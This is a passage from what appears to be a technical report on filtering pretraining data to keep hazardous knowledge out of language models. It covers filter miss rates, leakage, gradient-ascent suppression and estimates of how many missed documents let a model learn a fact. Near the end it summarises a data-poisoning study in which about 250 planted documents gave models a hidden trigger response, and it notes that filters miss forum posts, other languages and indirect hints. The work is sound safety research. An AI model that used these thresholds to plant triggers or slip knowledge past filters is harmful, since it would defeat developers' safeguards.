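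Even a classifier that recognized medical text perfectly could miss some of the text that most improves a model's medical ability, because that text may not look medical. The researchers trained their classifier to recognize text about medicine, and they acknowledge that some very influential tokens could get through for this reason.

They also tested starting the filter late. When they left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective. The clean text that followed didn't make the model forget everything it had learned, so documents missed early in training can still affect the final model.

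### Leaving target text in on purpose

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied misses without adding false positives. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories in the data. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a few of these stories.

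Here too, the few examples a filter misses can add up to a lot of text. They report that 20% of the Spanish text is 144 million tokens, so a filter that misses 1% of all the Spanish text leaves about 7 million. A language is also easier to learn from the remaining text than a list of separate facts is, because almost any Spanish story teaches the common words and grammar.

The researchers proposed a method that tolerates misses better than filtering does. They set aside a small part of the network and let text labelled as Spanish change only that part. After training, they set its weights to zero. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the same part, because the model already processed Spanish there. After training with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000.

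The researchers divide the second number by the first to get a measure they call leakage, which is 0.7% here. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any documents the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. The researchers also tried removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method beat filtering at any given level of general ability, but it slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. They call these results a proof of concept because they measured only loss and their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

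### The price of a stricter cut-off

A developer who keeps the filter can reduce misses by removing text on weaker evidence. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with up to 521 million parameters by varying the score at which their classifier flagged a token. Stricter filters gave a better balance between lost medical knowledge and retained general knowledge as models grew, but they made every model somewhat worse in all areas. The researchers explain the better balance by suggesting that a very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from what remains.

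They conclude from this that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computation. The experiment supports this only partly, because it used their best classifier at different cut-offs. A stricter cut-off helps with missed text that the classifier gave a middling score, but it can't help much with text that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, or with the randomly flipped labels in their error experiment.

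In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, using a classifier trained on labels from another language model. The table applies their figures to 1,000 medical documents at three cut-offs to show the drawback.

| Cut-off | Medical documents missed | Other documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 490 | about 30 |
| Best F1 score | 150 | about 330 |
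| Strict filter | 10 | about 1,210 |

The strict filter misses 140 fewer documents than the filter with the best F1 score, but it removes almost 900 more harmless ones, or about six for each miss avoided. A high F1 score is therefore a poor guide to the best cut-off when misses are much worse than false positives. These miss rates were measured against the language model's labels, which had an F1 score of 0.89 against 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand.

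Glarou and Jaggi used the strict filter, which removed 20% of all tokens. In a model with about one billion parameters, it cut the average per-token probability of correct answers to medical questions by about 72%. For biology questions, the probability fell by 36%, although the researchers wanted to keep that knowledge. Some of this damage would occur even with perfect labels, because medical documents also teach biology. Results on other subjects hardly changed.

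### Training against the removed subject

Glarou and Jaggi tested whether the removed documents could be used to make a model resist learning the subject. Every 50 training steps, they added one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of these documents. This step, called gradient ascent, reverses the usual direction of training. The added steps increased computation by about 2%.

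They then trained the finished models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, and the one with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the model with suppression needed only three times as many. Suppression therefore makes the knowledge harder to restore, but restoring it still takes little training, since 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of what the larger model was pretrained on.

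Suppression may do little about what the filter misses. The researchers note that a missed document stays in the ordinary training data and out of the set used for suppression, so suppression can counteract it only if the effect spreads to similar text. The effect did spread to medical papers and exam questions outside that set. But if the classifier overlooks a whole topic, the model trains on that topic without direct suppression. The experiment didn't vary the classifier's quality, so it can't show how serious this would be.

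The same study shows why loss on a subject is a poor measure of factual knowledge. A filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after about 120,000 tokens of further training. But over that training, its loss on the right answers to medical questions went from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above it. The model had apparently picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning the answers. Rathi and Radford also calculated the compute slowdown from loss on medical papers, so it can't be converted into a number of facts learned or missed.

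### Whether larger models make misses more dangerous

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the compute slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. Larger models also trained on more text, so they saw more medical tokens that the filters had missed, but not enough to catch up with unfiltered models. Filtered models did improve at medicine, as they did in the protein experiments, but unfiltered models improved faster, which is why the slowdown grew.

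The researchers warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. Their largest model had 1.8 billion, and the largest in the label-flipping experiment had 521 million. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give monitoring software more text to check.

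Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about filters and infer that larger models need more accurate ones. They base this on research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. The comparison is loose because planted documents all teach the same behaviour, while the documents a filter misses may cover many different facts.

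As models get larger, the slowdown from filtering and the danger from misses can both grow. A larger filtered model could fall further behind an unfiltered one on medicine as a whole, yet learn more of the particular facts that the filter missed, because larger models can learn rarer facts.

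## How many missed documents a filter can afford

The estimates below are this report's own calculations from exposure counts for harmless facts and assumed miss rates. They help show which assumptions matter most, but nobody has checked them against a filtered model.

### Comparing the counts

Most of the controlled experiments used small models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models closer in scale to those people use, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times each. They chose at random how often each text would appear, so the common texts were not inherently easier to learn than the rare ones.

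| Study | Model size and training text | Count and result | Test | What counts as an exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters; web text | 1 to 21 in 1.5 trillion tokens for any gain to last (projected) | Log probability | A training step that includes the passage |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion; 100 billion tokens of web text | 16 for close to 100% correct | Missing detail, with most of the biography in the prompt | An identical copy of the biography |
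| Lu and Zhang | 42.5 million; 1 billion tokens of web text and biographies | 10 for 20% correct, 100 for 80% | First token of the answer | A biography in varied wording |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million; 32 billion tokens of web text and biographies | 75 for almost none correct, 100 for 80% | Exact answer | A biography of the person |
| Christoph and colleagues | 360 million; 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 110 for 50% correct | Multiple choice | A sentence that contains both names |
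| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million; 7.2 billion tokens | 1,000 for 96% correct | Multiple choice | A short document that states or implies the fact |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Many sizes; biographies only | 100 for 1 bit per parameter, 1,000 for 2 bits | Information stored in the whole model | A biography in varied wording |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion; multilingual text | 10 for 25% correct, 10,000 for 55% | Exact written answer | A document that contains both names |

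Estimates range from about ten to a thousand exposures partly because they measure different points on the learning curve. Lu and Zhang's 10 is where recall begins, Gaber and colleagues' 1,000 is where accuracy stops rising, and Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 is what it takes to fill a model to capacity.

The studies also differ in which documents they count. Many of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted don't state the fact, and some that Gaber and colleagues wrote only hint at it, so both counts are higher than counts of plain statements would be.

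The number of copies a model needs can depend on the test, even within one study. After 16 copies, the eight-billion-parameter model in *Hubble* supplied missing details almost perfectly when the prompt contained most of the biography, but its accuracy fell considerably when the prompt gave only the person's name. It also learned some details in a biography, such as occupations and email addresses, at different rates from others. Wei and colleagues found that a model's loss on Wikipedia passages dropped clearly after four copies, but the model began to recite the text only after 16.

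Model size and the amount of other training text explain much of the remaining difference. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model needed about 2.7 exposures per billion tokens, and in their experiments the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. Scaling their figure gives about 37 exposures per billion tokens for Lu and Zhang's much smaller model, which needed between 10 and 100. For the eight-billion-parameter model in *Hubble*, the same scaling gives about 0.09 per billion, or nine exposures in 100 billion tokens, compared with the 16 that produced nearly perfect answers on the easiest test. The tests differ, so some of this agreement may be luck.

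### A simple limit on source documents

Suppose D documents state a fact, a filter misses a share m of them, and the developers train on the remaining data p times. On average,

surviving exposures = D × m × p.

The fact stays below an exposure threshold T as long as

D < T / (m × p).

With a threshold of 30 exposures, a miss rate of 1% and one pass over the data, the limit is 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 documents. The table gives the limits for other values, also for one pass.

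| Exposure threshold | 10% missed | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 documents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Olmo 3's web pool contained 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, so 3,000 documents would be about one in three million. If the developers later repeated those documents seven times, the limit would fall from 3,000 to about 430.

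At a threshold of 30, published miss rates allow between 200 and 3,000 source documents. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a 2% miss rate, which allows 1,500. Glarou and Jaggi's filter missed 1% of medical documents with a strict cut-off, which allows 3,000, and 15% with the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, which allows 200. Both studies measured these rates on labelled test documents, and real web pages may be harder to catch.

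These limits are based on averages, so they leave no margin for chance. If 3,000 documents state a fact and the filter misses each one independently with a probability of 1%, between 20 and 41 will usually get through, and about half of all such facts would reach 30 exposures. To keep each fact's chance of reaching 30 below 1%, the limit must drop to about 1,870 documents. At the same 1% risk, the limit falls from 1,000 documents to about 410 for a threshold of 10, and from 10,000 to about 7,800 for a threshold of 100.

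A model may still learn some facts below a threshold of 10. Lu and Zhang's model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, but a subject can have thousands of facts. If a model learned 2% of 1,000 such facts, it would know 20 of them. In *Hubble*, models trained on 100 billion tokens also did better on PopQA questions whose text had appeared even once in training. That text is probably easier to learn from than ordinary prose, because the model is later tested on the same question.

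### A limit based on the gap between exposures

The learnability threshold of Chang and colleagues leads to a different limit. If a model can build up knowledge of a fact only when exposures are less than G tokens apart, then in a run of N tokens the fact needs more than N / G evenly spaced exposures. For a filter with miss rate m and one pass over the data, the limit is

D < N / (G × m).

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The table assumes a run of that length and uses the gaps projected for OLMo's seven-billion-parameter model, which range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens.

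| Longest gap that allows learning | Surviving exposures allowed | 10% missed | 1% missed | 0.1% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion tokens | about 210 | 2,100 documents | 21,000 | 210,000 |
| 100 billion tokens | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 1.1 trillion tokens | about 13 | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |

At a miss rate of 1%, the limit based on the gap is between 1,300 and 21,000 documents, and the limit based on the simple count is between 1,000 and 10,000. How much the two ranges overlap depends on the length of the run. In a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, the limit based on the gap falls to between 130 and 2,100 documents, while the limit based on the count stays the same.

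The two methods can also disagree about a single fact. If a fact appears 100 times in 15 trillion tokens, a count threshold of 100 implies that the model learns it. But those exposures are 150 billion tokens apart on average. If gains disappear after 100 billion tokens, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and training longer at that rate will not help. In a run of one trillion tokens, 20 exposures are only 50 billion tokens apart on average, so some of each gain would last until the next exposure, even though 20 is below a count threshold of 30.

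This second disagreement is easier to resolve, because the gap method measures only whether some gain in log probability lasts, while the counts come mostly from tests of whether the model answers correctly. In the first disagreement, the methods do conflict, and the evidence for the gap method is weak because it depends on extending forgetting curves far beyond the measurements.

Real exposures also arrive irregularly. If 100 of them fall at random in 15 trillion tokens, nearly half the gaps between them will be shorter than 100 billion tokens. A fact whose average gap is too long could therefore still build up for a while when several exposures come close together. A cautious developer would calculate both limits and use the lower one.

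### When misses cluster

The simple formula uses one miss rate for every document. If different kinds of document have different miss rates, the number of surviving exposures is

p × (D₁m₁ + D₂m₂ + …),

where D₁ is the number of documents of the first kind that state the fact, m₁ is the miss rate for that kind, and so on.

Suppose a filter has to remove 10,000 documents on a subject, made up of 9,850 articles and 150 forum posts. It misses 25 of the articles and 75 of the posts. Its overall miss rate is 1%, but it misses about 0.25% of the articles and 50% of the posts. At a threshold of 30 exposures, the limit is nearly 12,000 documents for a fact that appears only in articles and 60 for one that appears only in forum posts. A developer who used the overall rate would set the limit for the forum-post fact at 3,000, which is fifty times too high.

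A blocklist can produce an even more extreme difference, because it lets through every document with too few of the listed terms. For a fact that people usually explain without technical terms, the miss rate would be close to 100%, and the limit would be about the same as the exposure threshold, so about 30 documents would be enough to reach a threshold of 30. Rathi and Radford's experiments don't cover such cases, because their deliberate labelling errors were random.

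A developer could look for clusters by reading the documents that a filter misses in a test. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 target documents would contain about 15 forum posts. The filter would miss about ten of the 1,000, including seven or eight posts, so the pattern would be easy to see. But this works only if the sample includes documents that the filter has never flagged, unlike the web pages in the *Deep Ignorance* test.

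Documents can also cluster by language, and a classifier trained on English text might miss most of the Russian documents on a subject. Little knowledge passed between languages in Gaber and colleagues' experiments, so a model could fail a test written entirely in English and still be able to answer the same questions correctly in Russian.

### Subjects with many facts

Some facts about a subject appear in far more documents than others. Suppose a subject has 1,000 facts, and the most common appears in 100,000 documents, the second in 50,000, the third in about 33,000, and so on, down to 100 for the rarest. If a model needs 30 exposures to learn a fact, a model trained on all the data could learn every one.

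A filter with the same 10% miss rate for every fact leaves 333 facts above the threshold. With a 1% miss rate, 33 remain, and with 0.1%, only the three most common do. Each tenfold cut in the miss rate removes about nine-tenths of the facts that were still learnable, starting with the least common.

The 33 facts that remain at a 1% miss rate would add only about 2.5 points to the average score on a four-option test. A test of a filter should therefore include the best-documented facts on the subject and score them separately.

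Whether these leftover facts are dangerous depends on the task. The most common ones are often in textbooks, where anyone can find them. A procedure that needs ten facts may fail if the model lacks one of them, and the rarest is the most likely to be missing. In that case, a limit calculated for single facts would be too strict, but it would be too lenient if the user already knew nine of the facts and needed the model only for the tenth.

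### Copies and rewordings

If a corpus still contains duplicates, a filter will usually keep or remove all the copies of a text together, which makes the number of surviving documents much less predictable. Suppose 1,000 documents state a fact and the miss rate is 1%, so that 10 survive on average. If all 1,000 texts are different and the misses are independent, the chance that 30 or more survive is less than one in a million. But if the documents are ten texts with 100 copies each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one text gets through and the model sees the fact 100 or more times.

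Removing duplicates before training solves most of this problem, since a missed text then counts only once. The problem can return if the developers repeat pages with high quality scores. A clear, well-written explanation of a hazardous fact might score well, so p could be higher for the documents that matter most.

How much a model learns from each exposure also depends on whether the wording varies. Wei and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on reworded biographies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, this model was more accurate on frequently inserted biographies than one trained on exact copies. But after training on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the model still couldn't answer the originals. A model may therefore learn more from a missed document that explains something in a new way than from another copy of an old one, but the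 benefit isn't reliable enough to quantify.

### Exposures late in training

The formula also gives every surviving exposure the same weight, wherever it falls in training. To test whether timing matters, Wei and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted all the copies during one part of the run. When the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout the run.

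Banaei and colleagues, however, found little difference between early and late documents. Their early documents had less time to be forgotten than those in *Hubble*, and the latest ones came when the weights were hardly changing. The value of a late exposure therefore depends on the training schedule, and neither result gives a general correction.

Timing matters most for developers who finish with a short stage of high-quality text, such as scientific papers. Suppose 30 documents about a fact survive the filter in a run of 15 trillion tokens. Spaced evenly, they are 500 billion tokens apart, which is longer than 14 of the 18 gaps that Chang and colleagues projected for their larger model. But if ten fall in the last 50 billion tokens, those ten are on average 5 billion tokens apart, which is shorter than every projected gap, and the model has little training left in which to forget the fact.

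A developer could respond by using a stricter filter in the final stage of training. This would discard relatively little text, because that stage is usually small. In *Deep Ignorance*, it was 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, so a filter that removed 20% of the text would discard 10 billion tokens there, compared with 110 billion if it ran throughout training.

Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early in training. A developer might do this with documents that have borderline classifier scores, instead of deleting them all. The model could still learn some of their content, as happened when Rathi and Radford started filtering late. Anyone with an early checkpoint would also have a model that had seen the documents recently.

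### Facts inferred from scattered hints

The simple formula counts only documents that state a fact, but a model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example had named it. They found such inference unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns.

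Fine-tuning concentrates the hints in a small set of texts, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in pretraining. *Hubble* includes a test under more ordinary conditions. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations into the training data in which people's remarks reflected a short description of their character, then tested whether the model could connect usernames with descriptions. The model did little better than guessing when it had to choose the right description for a username from ten options. In the most favourable version of the test, which asked for the right username for a description, the eight-billion-parameter model reached 34% accuracy after 64 copies of the conversation.

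By comparison, 16 copies were enough for nearly perfect answers about details the biographies stated outright, at least when the prompt included most of the biography. Hints therefore seem to be much less effective than statements, and whether the model can use them depends on how someone asks.

Documents that only hint at a fact could still matter because a filter is more likely to miss them. Suppose 100 documents state a fact plainly and another 1,000 only hint at it. A filter that misses 1% of plain statements leaves one of the 100. If the hints contain none of the terms the filter looks for, all 1,000 remain. If each hint teaches the model a twentieth as much as a plain statement, the model gets the equivalent of about 51 exposures, 50 of them from hints, which the simple formula ignores. Nobody has measured how much a hint teaches a model in pretraining, so the one-twentieth is only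 an illustration.

A token filter could also leave hints inside the documents it edits. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that with loss masking, the model may still learn to represent the meaning of the medical words it reads. Removing the words prevents this but makes the remaining text less coherent.

### Count, share and larger models

A limit of 3,000 documents assumes that a model needs the same number of exposures however long it trains. If a fact instead has to make up a certain share of the training data, a longer run requires more exposures. The evidence is mixed, and the best-known result supporting a fixed count is not about learning facts.

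A 2025 study of data poisoning by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce nonsense in response to a trigger phrase, while 100 did not reliably work. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on text in proportion to its size, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

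A share rule would also roughly predict the constant count across model sizes. According to Gu and colleagues' power law, the share needed to learn a fact should fall by a factor of about 35 between the smallest and largest of these models, while the amount of training text rises by a factor of about 22. The number of exposures needed would therefore fall by a little over a third, which would be hard to notice in an experiment that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents.

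A better way to separate the effects of count and share is to change the amount of training text and keep the model the same. The poisoning researchers trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, and the response still appeared after about the same number of planted documents. Wei and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested memory for text and facts. With the same number of copies, their eight-billion-parameter model remembered less on nearly every test after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. Share therefore matters in their experiment, though they don't show that five times as much text requires five times as many copies.

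The difference may come from what the models had to learn. The planted documents all taught the same response, and success was easy because almost any nonsense counted, whereas a fact has only one right answer. The trigger phrase is also rare in ordinary text, so later training may do little to weaken the response to it, while the words in a fact appear in many other contexts. The planted documents were also long, totaling about 420,000 tokens, but 250 ten-token statements of a fact would total only 2,500.

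The poisoning result is therefore poor evidence that 250 missed documents would teach a model a hazardous fact, or that 100 would be safe. Anthropic says the pattern might not hold in larger models or for more complex behaviour.

If share determines what a model learns, model size matters a great deal. Wei and colleagues found that their eight-billion-parameter model remembered more than the one-billion-parameter model on every task, given the same number of copies. The table applies Gu and colleagues' power law to a training run of 15 trillion tokens, with a miss rate of 1% and one pass over the data. The last column gives the highest miss rate at which a fact that appears in 10,000 documents would stay below the threshold.

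| Model size | Exposures needed | Source documents allowed | Tolerable miss rate for 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | about 1,600 | 160,000 | 16% |
| 70 billion | about 110 | 11,000 | 1.1% |
| 405 billion | about 15 | 1,500 | 0.15% |

These figures extrapolate a rule derived from small models and invented biographies to models about 1,000 times larger, so the last row in particular could be far off. A fixed threshold of 30 exposures would be much too cautious for the smallest model in the table, but for the largest it would allow twice as many documents as the share rule does. A developer who reuses a filter on the same data for a larger model can't assume that the old miss rate is still low enough.
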